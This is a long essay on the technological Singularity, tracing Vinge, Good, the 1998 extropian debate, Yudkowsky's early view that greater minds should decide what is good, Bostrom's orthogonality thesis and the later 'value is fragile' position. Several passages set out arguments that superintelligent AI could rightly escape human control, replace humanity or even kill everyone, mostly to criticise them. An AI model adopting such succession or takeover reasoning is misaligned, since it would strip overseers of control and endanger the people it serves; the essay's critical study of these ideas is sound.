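# Human values, lived experience and the redesign of minds after a technological Singularity

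## The Singularity and what its early advocates hoped for

The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that its advocates expect to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, gave the word this sense. In the 1990s a small circle of writers, philosophers and programmers debated the idea, largely by email. Most of them thought that greater-than-human minds were possible, and many hoped to become such minds. They disagreed about what should survive the change. Some wanted to keep human values and their own memories, while others would let the greater minds decide what is good. Their disagreement involved an older philosophical question about whether a person who alters their own mind far enough still exists to enjoy the result.

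### From the intelligence explosion to the Singularity

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of machines that improve machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

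In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

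The definition guarantees the first improvement but not how fast later ones follow, because each may be harder to find than the last. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that engineers make the easy gains first, and that students who learn how to learn do not become infinitely productive. In a simple model, a stock of knowledge X feeds its own growth according to dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the next gain. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth continues but is slower than exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defended models of this last kind as possible descriptions of growth for a time, since other forces may take over before anything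 becomes infinite.

Vinge did not claim that anything would become infinite either. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the word for a point at which old models of the world fail. He listed four routes to it:

- computers that "awake" with superhuman intelligence
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
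- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy that change would be fast. Natural selection slowly tests solutions in the world itself, while humans simulate them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. For the same reason, Vinge rejected Good's picture of a docile machine. He argued that a superhuman mind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

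He also distinguished two levels of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. For anyone who hopes to survive as a superhuman, a faster version might be recognisably the same person with more time to think, but it is much less clear what a strongly superhuman version would share with the original.

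Vinge reduced his idea to two claims in *Singularity* (1998), during that year's debate. The first is that superhuman intelligence seems plausible if technical progress continues for some years. The second is that its existence would then bring forms of progress that people understand less well than any past advance.

Other people meant other things by the word. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had by then distinguished three versions:

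- **Transcension.** People become something more than human, and unknowable to people now, by augmenting themselves or moving their minds onto computers.
- **Inflexion point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the Singularity is the moment at which acceleration gives way to slowing. In the standard equation for such a curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, knowledge X grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards a ceiling K. The turn comes when X reaches half of K.
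- **Prediction horizon.** Beyond a certain date, people today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

Of the three versions, only the transcension directly raises the question of what happens to a person who goes through it. An inflexion point could pass without altering how anyone's mind works, and a prediction horizon is a limit on what people can now foresee. Sandberg still thought the transcension the most dangerous version, because it tempts people to stop thinking about the world afterwards on the grounds that nothing can be known about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Hopes for life after the Singularity therefore make sense only if some of it is predictable.

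### The extropians and the exchange of 1998

Much of this argument took place among the extropians, a movement that formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, later president of its Extropy Institute. They were transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to overcome human limits. They used "extropy" to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The movement published a journal and ran an email list where enthusiasts and sceptics talked daily.

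Some terms used by early advocates of the Singularity need defining. A posthuman is a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any present human can reach. An upload is a mind copied or transferred from a brain and run on a computer. Self-modification means deliberately changing the workings of one's own mind, such as its memory, emotions, intelligence or values. Taking a drug that sharpens attention is a mild example, while an upload removing their own capacity for jealousy would be a drastic one.

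Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen replied, but those three did not. Hanson's August notice to the extropians' list, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), set a limit of 1,500 words per commenter. Vinge answered them in writing, and an open debate ran on the list from 6 to 20 September. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted the exchange under the names of Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

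The thirteen disagreed about the Singularity. More himself expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought a superintelligence would still need money, collaborators and time for physical work. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book *The Spike* had appeared the year before, defended indefinitely long and "ceaselessly revised" lives against the complaint that life is sweet only because it ends. Bostrom thought that the people who built a superintelligence should be able to influence its values. Alexander Chislenko, who was designing a model economy for independent software agents, told readers who feared losing themselves to think of the self as a process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most fervent advocate in the group, said that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity.

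### The hopes they stated

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described his fears about the Singularity before his hopes. He considered human extinction possible, but not the most frightening possibility. He could also imagine minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger minds. Some of these components might be so single-minded that people of his time would have put them in a mental hospital. Near the end, he asked what people would want if they could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes.

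He hoped first that humans would become their own successors, and that "our knowledge of our roots" would temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. There could be a golden age that also involved progress, which the biologist Gunther Stent had thought impossible. People could live forever, or at least for as long as they could make the universe last.

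The opening wish explains Vinge's interest in what he called intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds through better tools, networks and interfaces. He expected this to be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he concluded that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", still carrying the competitive instincts that evolution gave their ancestors. A creature built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators. The successor with the best claim to be human is therefore not obviously the one to trust, and knowledge of our roots matters a great deal in Vinge's list because it is the only item that would restrain a powerful mind from within.

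Vinge ended with the consolation that, although mind and self would become far more changeable, much of what we value ("knowledge, memory, thought") need never be lost. He did not say whose memory he meant. In the world he described in the same passage, where minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves, a memory might well outlast the person who formed it.

More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out seven principles, two of which bear directly on the redesign of minds. Perpetual Progress means seeking more intelligence and wisdom and an indefinite lifespan, and removing "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" to self-realisation. Under this principle, More treats humanity as a transitional stage between an animal past and a posthuman future. Self-Transformation means continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement through critical thinking, experiment,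 and biological and neurological augmentation.

More posted a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) to the list on 4 September, two days before the debate with Vinge opened, and asked members to criticize it. The new version replaced the 1995 principle of "Boundless Expansion" with "Perpetual Progress". More (2000) explained in a message headed *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* that the old name had suggested growth for its own sake to many readers, and that the new one stressed improvement. The change makes the principle easier to defend, but improvement is harder to measure than expansion because it requires a standard, and More invites people to revise their standards along with everything else.

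More was aware of some of the danger. He wrote that extropians seek to become better than they are "while affirming our current worth", and that self-esteem cannot mean self-satisfaction, since an inquiring mind can always imagine a better self. Under a separate principle, Self-Direction, individuals decide for themselves how to change or stay the same, and More rejected any coercion. This protects people from being remade by others, but less from what they may freely choose. None of the seven principles is about keeping one's past. As far as the principles go, today's extropian is connected to the future posthuman only by having chosen the steps that led to it.

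*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave the most expansive version of the hope. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. Yudkowsky hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, "endless growth for every human being". He insisted on "every human being", so a person who wanted to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind did not count as a Singularitarian. He also accepted that the Apotheosis might be unattainable, for instance if superintelligences had no particular reason to be fond of humanity.

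### Four things that "value" can mean

All these writers wanted something of value to exist after the Singularity, but they did not all want the same kind of thing. "Something of value" has at least four meanings here, and an argument that succeeds for one can fail for the others.

The phrase "human values" can refer to values in the strict sense, the standards an agent uses to judge and choose. When Good asked his contemporaries to give machines the aim of serving human beings, he was talking about the standards future agents would hold.

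The phrase can also refer to good things that will exist regardless of who cares about them. Vinge's unaltered humans might live in comfort for a million years because allowing it took superhuman minds few resources. Their comfort would be good even if nobody in power thought about it.

Some writers had in mind an objective good, a truth about what is worth pursuing that does not depend on what anyone believes and that people may not have discovered yet. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where no one had thought to question it, and people today may be making equally large mistakes. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously enough to refuse to hope for any Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good.

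Finally, people treasure particular things in their own lives. A woman who remembers her father teaching her to swim values the memory as more than an example of parental kindness, and she would not exchange it for someone else's equally happy memory. Her lived experience is what she has been through as she felt it, including her memories and what they mean to her.

Preserving human values and preserving a particular human life are separate projects, although the early advocates often spoke of them together. A posthuman civilisation could keep human standards, fill the galaxy with good things and be right about the objective good, yet contain nobody who remembers learning to swim in the twentieth century. An upload might also keep all her memories but live in a universe run on standards she finds repellent.

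### Keeping a life and changing a mind

The two projects overlap in the hope for a very long life. Medicine that only stopped the body from ageing would leave the mind largely unchanged. Uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer, would also produce a record of its memories, habits and fears, and people who understood that record well enough could edit it. A woman who remembers an afternoon with her father could keep that memory for as long as the machine runs. She could also dull it, sharpen it, or become someone whom it no longer moves.

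She would also have reasons to use that power. Under More's principles, she should never settle for the self she has. Yudkowsky's Apotheosis consists of growth. Vinge thought she would eventually have to change, because a mind that stayed at the same capacity could not live forever. Each change might be one she wanted, and might leave her better off by the standards she held at the time. But she uploaded to go on living her own life, which mattered to her as the person she was before the changes began, and even changes she welcomed could gradually alter the mind whose life she wanted to preserve.

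## Leaving the question of what is good to greater minds

Yudkowsky thought that even the loss of such a life might be worth accepting. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 exchange, he argued that people should create minds greater than their own, whatever those minds did with humanity, because they would know better than humans what is worth wanting. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled once wanting to walk as an upload through the worlds of his favourite science fiction and to explore the galaxy without ever dying. He had also felt sure that superintelligences would be ethical and would therefore raise him to their level. He came to distrust that belief because it suited his wishes so well. By September 1998 he was willing to accept that his work might end in a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race.

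### The argument of 1998

Yudkowsky's comment and the emails he sent that December contain an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral questions have true answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. No human being knows what the ultimate good is.
3. Minds of greater intelligence would be better at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about.
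4. Until someone knows the ultimate good, therefore, the best thing to aim at is the creation of greater intelligence.

Intelligence matters in this argument as a means to an unknown end. The conclusion still holds if the greater minds decide to kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that their reasons would then be so compelling that the victims would agree to die if they were intelligent enough to understand those reasons. He denied that this amounted to advocating extermination. Paul Hughes, another member of the list, quoted back to him a passage in which Yudkowsky explained that he had only agreed to accept the judgement of superintelligence, even if he knew that it would lead to human deaths.

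Hughes had said that his first allegiance was to himself. Yudkowsky (1998) told him that by putting survival first he was embracing "genetic puppet strings", since evolution had given people the wish to survive for its own ends. Yudkowsky compared choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination, because he thought that goals correspond to something real, just as what people see usually corresponds to physical objects.

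Yudkowsky's own comparison weakens his point about evolution. Eyes also evolved because they helped their owners survive and reproduce, and they still show people real objects. The wish to live is therefore not an error just because it evolved. To show that it is an error, Yudkowsky would need independent knowledge of what is good, which he said nobody had.

Yudkowsky also argued that if morality has no true answers, there is no true reason for him not to behave as if it had some. Alejandro Dubrovsky objected that there is a third possibility, in which moral answers are real but differ from one person to another, so that a person could still be wrong about them. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this and said he should have called the answers independent of opinion, not independent of the observer. The concession matters for anyone who hopes to keep their own life, because if what is good for a woman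 depends partly on her attachments, a superintelligence could discover what is good for itself and still have to consult her about what is good for her.

Bostrom disputed the claim that people don't know what is good. He wrote on 4 December that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could name many similar truths. If one of those truths is that people now alive should have the chance to survive, it affects how hard anyone should push for the Singularity. He thought that if a one-year delay would greatly increase everybody's chance of living through it, waiting would be right.

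Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not know that torture was wrong. He put the probability that it was not right at 90 per cent or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also compared Bostrom's confidence to that of someone 500 years ago defending a flat Earth. Bostrom answered that knowing something does not require complete certainty and that his case would work equally well with probabilities (quoted in Yudkowsky, 1998).

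Bostrom has the stronger argument here. People who were wrong about the shape of the Earth still knew a great deal else, and later astronomers built on that knowledge to correct the error. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a moral claim is sure enough to act on it, as Yudkowsky's remark about shooting the torturer shows.

Yudkowsky gave a more practical answer on delay. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and a slower approach would give humanity more time to destroy itself. At that rate, about 55 million people die in a year. Roughly six billion people were alive in 1998, so a one-year delay would save more lives than were lost during it if it raised everyone's chance of survival by about one percentage point and added no new dangers. The right choice therefore depends on estimates of risk, which people must make before any superintelligence exists to help them.

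The premise about greater minds combines three claims, about knowledge, motivation and power. The claim about power is easy to grant. The claim about knowledge conflicts with another passage Yudkowsky wrote that week, which Fabulich (1998) quoted and questioned. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humans have no moral perceptions and cannot test the value of any choice by experiment. He took this as a reason to build better minds, but a better mind also needs evidence. A brilliant astronomer who had never seen the sky or read anyone else's observations would learn no astronomy. If humans have no moral evidence, it is unclear where a superintelligence would get any, and if they have some, they are less ignorant than the argument requires.

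The remaining claim, about motivation, is that greater minds would act on the good once they found it. Yudkowsky relied on this claim when he told Bostrom to leave moral obligations to the superintelligences. He said that if saving people is truly right, they will see this and do it. He admitted that there would be a real problem if they were not bound by morality, and that he saw no way to find out except by trying.

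### The interim goal system

Yudkowsky turned the same reasoning into a design for an artificial mind that would need no goals from its makers. He called it the interim goal system and set out its steps in a message to Bostrom in February 1999.

The mind starts with no goals and considers two possibilities. Either at least one goal has real value, or every goal has a value of zero. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so this possibility gives the mind no reason to prefer one action to another. Let p be the probability that some goal has real value, and let V(a) be the value of an action a if so. The expected value of the action is then

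p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a).

When the mind compares actions a and b, the difference between them is p × [V(a) − V(b)]. The two actions rank the same way for any p greater than zero. The mind can therefore act as if some goal has real value without believing that one does.

The mind does not know which goal that is, so it uses rules that apply to goals in general. One such rule is that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it. Thinking about the unknown goal therefore has some provisional value, as does becoming more intelligent. These aims are "interim" because the mind replaces them once it discovers what is really valuable.

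Dubrovsky raised a problem with the sign of V. For every possible goal there is an opposite goal, and a mind that knows nothing has no reason to think either more likely. Their values then cancel, since ½ × V + ½ × (−V) = 0, and the mind again has no reason to act. Yudkowsky answered that, whichever goal is correct, it is good for a superintelligence to discover it and act on it. This removes the symmetry only if the mind will act on what it discovers, which is the earlier claim about motivation.

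The zero in the formula causes more trouble when a person uses the argument, as Yudkowsky did. A mind with no wishes loses nothing if no goal has real value, but a woman with friends cares whether they die even if there is no objective good. Her calculation has another term, (1 − p) × S(a), where S(a) is how much the action matters by her own standards. When that term differs between her options, the size of p affects what she should do. If she thinks an objective good is unlikely, she has little reason to risk her friends' lives for it.

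Bostrom also doubted that a mind could do without goals, since he held that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action. Yudkowsky maintained that he could write a mind that worked without initial goals, even if morality was subjective. The answer depends largely on what counts as a goal. A program that treats the search for the correct goal as a reason to act already has a disposition that its programmers gave it, since they could have built one that reached the same conclusions and then did nothing.

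### Whether a redesigned mind would still enjoy chocolate

Some of Yudkowsky's readers expected to keep their present tastes after becoming superintelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the other commenters, Yudkowsky (1998) called them "futurian chocolateers" because they assumed they would still enjoy chocolate. He thought such a taste could not survive repeated redesign.

People like sweet and fatty food because of evolution, not reasoning. Yudkowsky called goals like this arbitrary, and contrasted them with goals that a mind can derive from other things it knows. A mind that improves itself must carry its goals over each time it changes its structure. If it drops a goal, it can work the goal out again only if it had reasons for it. He concluded that a long series of changes would remove the arbitrary goals and leave the reasoned ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this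 outcome becomes certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for minds that humans could design, and thought it nearly certain to happen in any case.

Many small changes could add up. Suppose a taste has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving 100 redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 500 is less than 1 per cent.

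He made a similar argument about human life as a whole. Most of what people take for granted, he said, rests ultimately on three foundations:

- **Evolution.** Survival and reproduction shaped human bodies and drives, but a superintelligence could design its successors directly.
- **Large-scale physics.** A basketball in flight contains an enormous number of particles that could be computing, and they do no more than trace a curve. A superintelligence would find better uses for matter.
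- **Game theory.** Social emotions such as loyalty and resentment help people to deal with rivals whose actions they must predict. After the Singularity there might be no scarce resources to compete for, or only one agent.

Yudkowsky considered the reply that people have already evolved, so their feelings no longer depend on evolution continuing. He accepted this for anyone who stayed at a human level of intelligence. An unaltered human could go on eating chocolate in a world run by superintelligences, and he thought old selves might survive in an archive. But he claimed that greater intelligence itself would dissolve the old feelings. Hope and fear might not survive in a mind that knew the probability of every statement, and pain would mean little to someone who knew exactly when it would end and what to do about it. Once the fear of change was gone, he thought, nothing would keep the person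 from a complete redesign.

The weak point is his assumption that only fear or inertia makes people want to stay as they are. The woman who remembers learning to swim with her father may refuse to give up that memory because she loves him. If she became far more intelligent, she could still love him and would be better at protecting the memory. She could keep copies, test each new version of herself and restore whatever it had lost. Her chance of keeping the memory through each change, which the calculation puts at 99 per cent, would then rise with every improvement, so her chance of keeping it through a long series of changes need not fall to zero.

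Yudkowsky's best evidence was that intelligent people already replace evolved goals with their own, for example by using contraception or giving up comfort for an idea. But their new goals draw on curiosity, affection and pride, which also evolved. Such people show that reflection can set one inherited desire against another, but they are weak evidence that it removes them all.

In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) later compared two imaginary artificial minds. He supposed that Bostrom had given one the fixed goal of maximising joy, without any reasons for it, while his own design derived its goals from its beliefs. Each mind then discovers that its way of storing goals is inefficient and replaces it. Bostrom's mind might decide that its unexplained goal was a by-product of the old method and discard it. Yudkowsky's mind could translate its reasons into the new form, although he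 admitted that it would shut itself down if it failed to plan for the change. It is a fair engineering point that a mind should understand why it has a goal before it rewrites itself, but it can do so without deriving the goal from pure logic. It could know that it seeks joy because its makers cared about joy, and protect the goal for as long as it cared about joy too.

### Bostrom's reply and the orthogonality thesis

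In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt against its goals and choose something worthier. He thought this was at most a law of human psychology, which need not apply to a superintelligence. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. In his view, if its makers avoided serious mistakes, a superintelligence would have the values they gave it and would keep the most fundamental of them.

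When a mind considers changing one of its values, it has to judge the change by its current values, because it has no other standards. The bench-builder will judge a change by how many benches it would then make. It would make fewer if it came to care about music, so it will leave its goal alone.

Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values whenever they convert to another religion. Bostrom replied that people adjust their lesser values in light of deeper ones, but do not rationally change the deepest. Puberty, for instance, changes what people want, but not through reasoning. Bostrom said that a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic may give up a belief in healing crystals without changing any value, because that belief is a mistaken opinion about facts. Yudkowsky asked whether "fundamental" then meant anything more than "whatever does not change".

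Human beings have no list of their fundamental values, so Bostrom could always explain a conversion by supposing a deeper value that stayed the same. His claim is clearer for an artificial mind with an explicit goal. We learn less from it about the woman who uploads herself, who may have many attachments that are about equally deep and no fixed rule for settling conflicts between them.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether knowing what is good makes anyone pursue it. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and proposed giving superintelligences strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He warned that a slightly wrong definition of "human" might condemn people to live forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He thought small errors in the original values would either cancel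 out or grow, and he had no idea where growing errors would lead. Bostrom (1998) thought safeguards could reduce the danger. A superintelligence could work out what people meant by moral terms, and its makers could let humans or their descendants democratically overrule its other laws.

Yudkowsky was right that a mind which keeps its goals will also keep its makers' errors. But this is also a reason not to leave the question of what is good to a greater mind. If a mind does not arrive at the truth on its own, refusing to give it good values does not make it any safer.

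In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom later stated part of his view as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding effective means to ends. The thesis covers which combinations are possible, not how likely they are or whether a mind would keep the goal it began with. Bostrom defended the stability of goals separately in the same paper, arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a mind whose final goal is to make benches could know all of them and still go on making benches.

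### What a moral realist can answer

To rescue the 1998 argument, moral realists, who believe in an objective good, must also claim that a rational mind that grasps moral truths will be moved by them. The philosopher David Chalmers explained what depends on this claim in a 2010 paper on the Singularity. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, most of his proposals for making superintelligence safe assume that values are independent of intelligence.

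That assumption comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. People use reason to work out how to get what they want, but the wants themselves come from elsewhere. Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds every rational being because it is rational, so anyone who acts wrongly is also reasoning badly. Chalmers observed that if Kant was right, people would have less control over the values of a superintelligent machine, but a more rational machine would have better values.

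A Kantian can therefore say that the bench-builder is less intelligent than it looks. It designs factories brilliantly but has never asked whether benches are worth making, or has asked and ignored the answer. Even if this is true, it gives little comfort, because a machine would get its power from its skill at finding means to ends. If it can have that skill without the rest of rationality, it could be unreasonable in Kant's sense and still take over the world.

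A realist has a better argument in how a superintelligence would get its goals. Human values are too complex for programmers to write down in full, so a mind that shares them will have to learn them. It must settle conflicts between people's judgements and extend those judgements to new cases, which is much of moral reasoning. Such a mind might correct its makers' mistakes, as people have sometimes corrected their parents'. But it would do so because its makers had set it the task of learning what is worth valuing, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depended on greater minds becoming good without any such instruction.

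### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up the view in stages. In March 1999 he told the list that he had separated the interim goal system from the idea of an objective morality. The system now assumed only that one option in each choice is the most correct, and he said readers could add "to the AI".

In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent beings would be extremely ethical, and that their ethics would look like kindness and love. He still called the first belief "probably true" but marked the second "unknown". He also said that he would choose the Apotheosis if there turned out to be no ultimate good, which replaced the zero in the formula with something he cared about. At about the same time, he set out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to design a mind with benevolent goals, so he no longer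 expected intelligence alone to supply them.

He rejected the old argument outright in a series of essays in 2008. In one of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traced his error to an unexamined assumption that what is right is the same thing as an argument that would persuade every possible mind. If no argument could do that, a superintelligence might hear the best case for kindness, find no fault in it and remain unmoved. He went on to argue that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human values in detail.

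His retraction is not itself evidence that the 1998 argument fails, since people abandon good arguments too. But he identified the same gap between recognising the good and being moved by it that Bostrom had pointed out ten years earlier.

### Replacement by worthy successors

Some writers reach a similar conclusion without expecting the greater minds to discover what is good. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a time, but the machines would then seek their own fortunes, as children do, while humanity faded away. Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them.

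Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, gave a more direct argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no single authority decides what humanity does, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level. He also said that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present humans, and he encouraged people to be proud of starting a new stage in the history of the universe, in which designed things take over from things that merely replicate.

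In 1998 Yudkowsky would have regarded a universe full of park benches as a disaster, unless the machine had discovered that benches really are the ultimate good. Sutton's argument puts no such condition on the successors, since it concerns only who will gain power. Even if all four of his steps are true, they do not show that the result is good. Similarly, everyone now alive will eventually die, but this gives nobody a reason to welcome a particular death or to stop looking for a cure.

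Moravec's comparison with children gives people a reason to care about their successors, but it works best when the children resemble their parents. Parents accept that their children will disagree with them, partly because they expect the children to love, suffer and enjoy things much as they did. A machine that felt nothing would have none of this in common with them, even if it kept perfect records of their lives. Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who has campaigned for what he calls a "worthy successor", accepts a version of this point. He would hand over the future only to a mind of great moral value, and consciousness is one of his requirements. To set that condition, he has to decide what is good before the successor exists.

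Advocates of succession also need to explain why anyone else should have to go when greater minds arrive. Bostrom conceded to Yudkowsky in 1998 that humans who refused to upload might be an inefficient use of matter, but he thought the universe had enough resources to support them. He called keeping them a "moral insurance policy", because human life might turn out to have great value and destroying it could not be undone.

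## Carrying human values into the future

Bostrom's insurance policy would protect the humans who stayed behind but would not determine what superintelligences did with the rest of the universe. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, he argued that this depends mainly on what their makers care about. Yudkowsky once hoped that greater minds would discover the good for themselves, but he later became the best-known defender of the view that the future will be good only if human values shape it.

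### The track hypothesis

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to use its technology to reshape the world to suit the values its makers had given it. Predicting what happens after the Singularity therefore means asking what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence appears. Each value they might plausibly hold has an attractor, Bostrom's term for the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. He expected matter throughout colonised space to settle into one of these states, perhaps very quickly. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once headed towards an attractor, would continue until they reached it.

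Suppose the makers of a superintelligence care only about pleasure. The superintelligence works out which arrangement of atoms produces the most pleasure and builds it in one star system after another. If its makers cared only about knowledge, the same technology would lead to a very different future.

The hypothesis predicts where the world will end up but doesn't imply that the outcome is good, since a cruel value would also lead to an attractor. It also assumes that one value becomes dominant. If several superintelligences with different values shared power, they might agree on a compromise that matched none of their values' attractors. Bostrom suspected that there might be no such rivals.

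### Whether anyone can foresee the outcome

If the world after the Singularity was unknowable, as Vinge had written in 1993, nobody could say which track it would take. He again drew a comparison with animals, arguing that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people.

Hanson doubted that minds form a ladder on which each creature is baffled by those well above it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have a general language that can describe many kinds of mind, including ones more capable than their own. Understanding posthumans might take new concepts, but he saw little reason to think nobody could explain them to us. He added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member to understand.

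Bostrom argued that people could know superintelligences were trying to create a universe of the greatest possible pleasure, even if they had no idea what living in it would feel like or what physical structures would produce that pleasure. He was also fairly confident that superintelligences would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

In his written replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he stood by at least his milder claim about less understandable progress. He had also come to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but whose unconscious work gave it extraordinarily good intuition. In a message to the list that September, he added that his claims left the form of the posthuman world open and that he liked to speculate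 about it. He returned to the goldfish in a 2008 interview, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, and said he was still more doubtful than most people that anyone could see past the Singularity.

The track hypothesis can still hold if the milder claim is true. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict the result, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. A similar forecast about a superintelligence is only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of its goals, so its makers need to know which goals they have given it.

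### From Friendly AI to fragile value

In his 2001 design, *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined a "Friendly" artificial mind as one whose behaviour benefits humans and does not harm them. He summed this up for human readers as the end of involuntary "pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but did not mean the phrase as an instruction to a machine.

Yudkowsky hoped for a mind that could correct its makers. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want as few accidents as possible and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which party was right and direct the cars accordingly. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer was wrong about what that was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong.

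Yudkowsky's standard of correctness had changed since 1998, although this position sounds similar. Earlier, the greater mind looked for an ultimate good that might require everyone's death. The Friendly AI of 2001 had to keep what people intuitively count as friendly, such as not killing them. It would also be guided by what its programmers meant, including any intention that it should become independent of their mistakes. Yudkowsky discussed the familiar story of a machine that destroys humanity to gain computing power for a mathematical problem. He pointed out that the story is frightening because everyone who hears it recognises that the machine is being unfriendly. People make that judgement using a great deal of mental machinery, which a Friendly AI would need to understand.

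He described what would happen without that understanding in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay that the website Read the Sequences reprints. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals, such as a dislike of inconsistency. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

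1. Human values have many components, which exist in human brains because of a particular evolutionary and cultural history.
2. Most possible minds do not share these values and would not acquire them by becoming more intelligent.
3. Valuable things come about because some agent that values them acts to create them.
4. Some components are so important that losing any one of them would leave the future nearly worthless.
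5. Therefore, a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth.

The first two premises restate Yudkowsky's break with his earlier view. The third has exceptions, because nobody had to value sunsets for them to exist. But a superintelligence that rearranges matter on a large scale would leave sunsets alone only if it cared about them or had no use for the materials. Yudkowsky supported the fourth premise, which is the most distinctive, with examples.

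### A future with everything except boredom

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all of human value but no boredom, meaning no desire to avoid doing the same thing over and over. This mind finds one highly optimised experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

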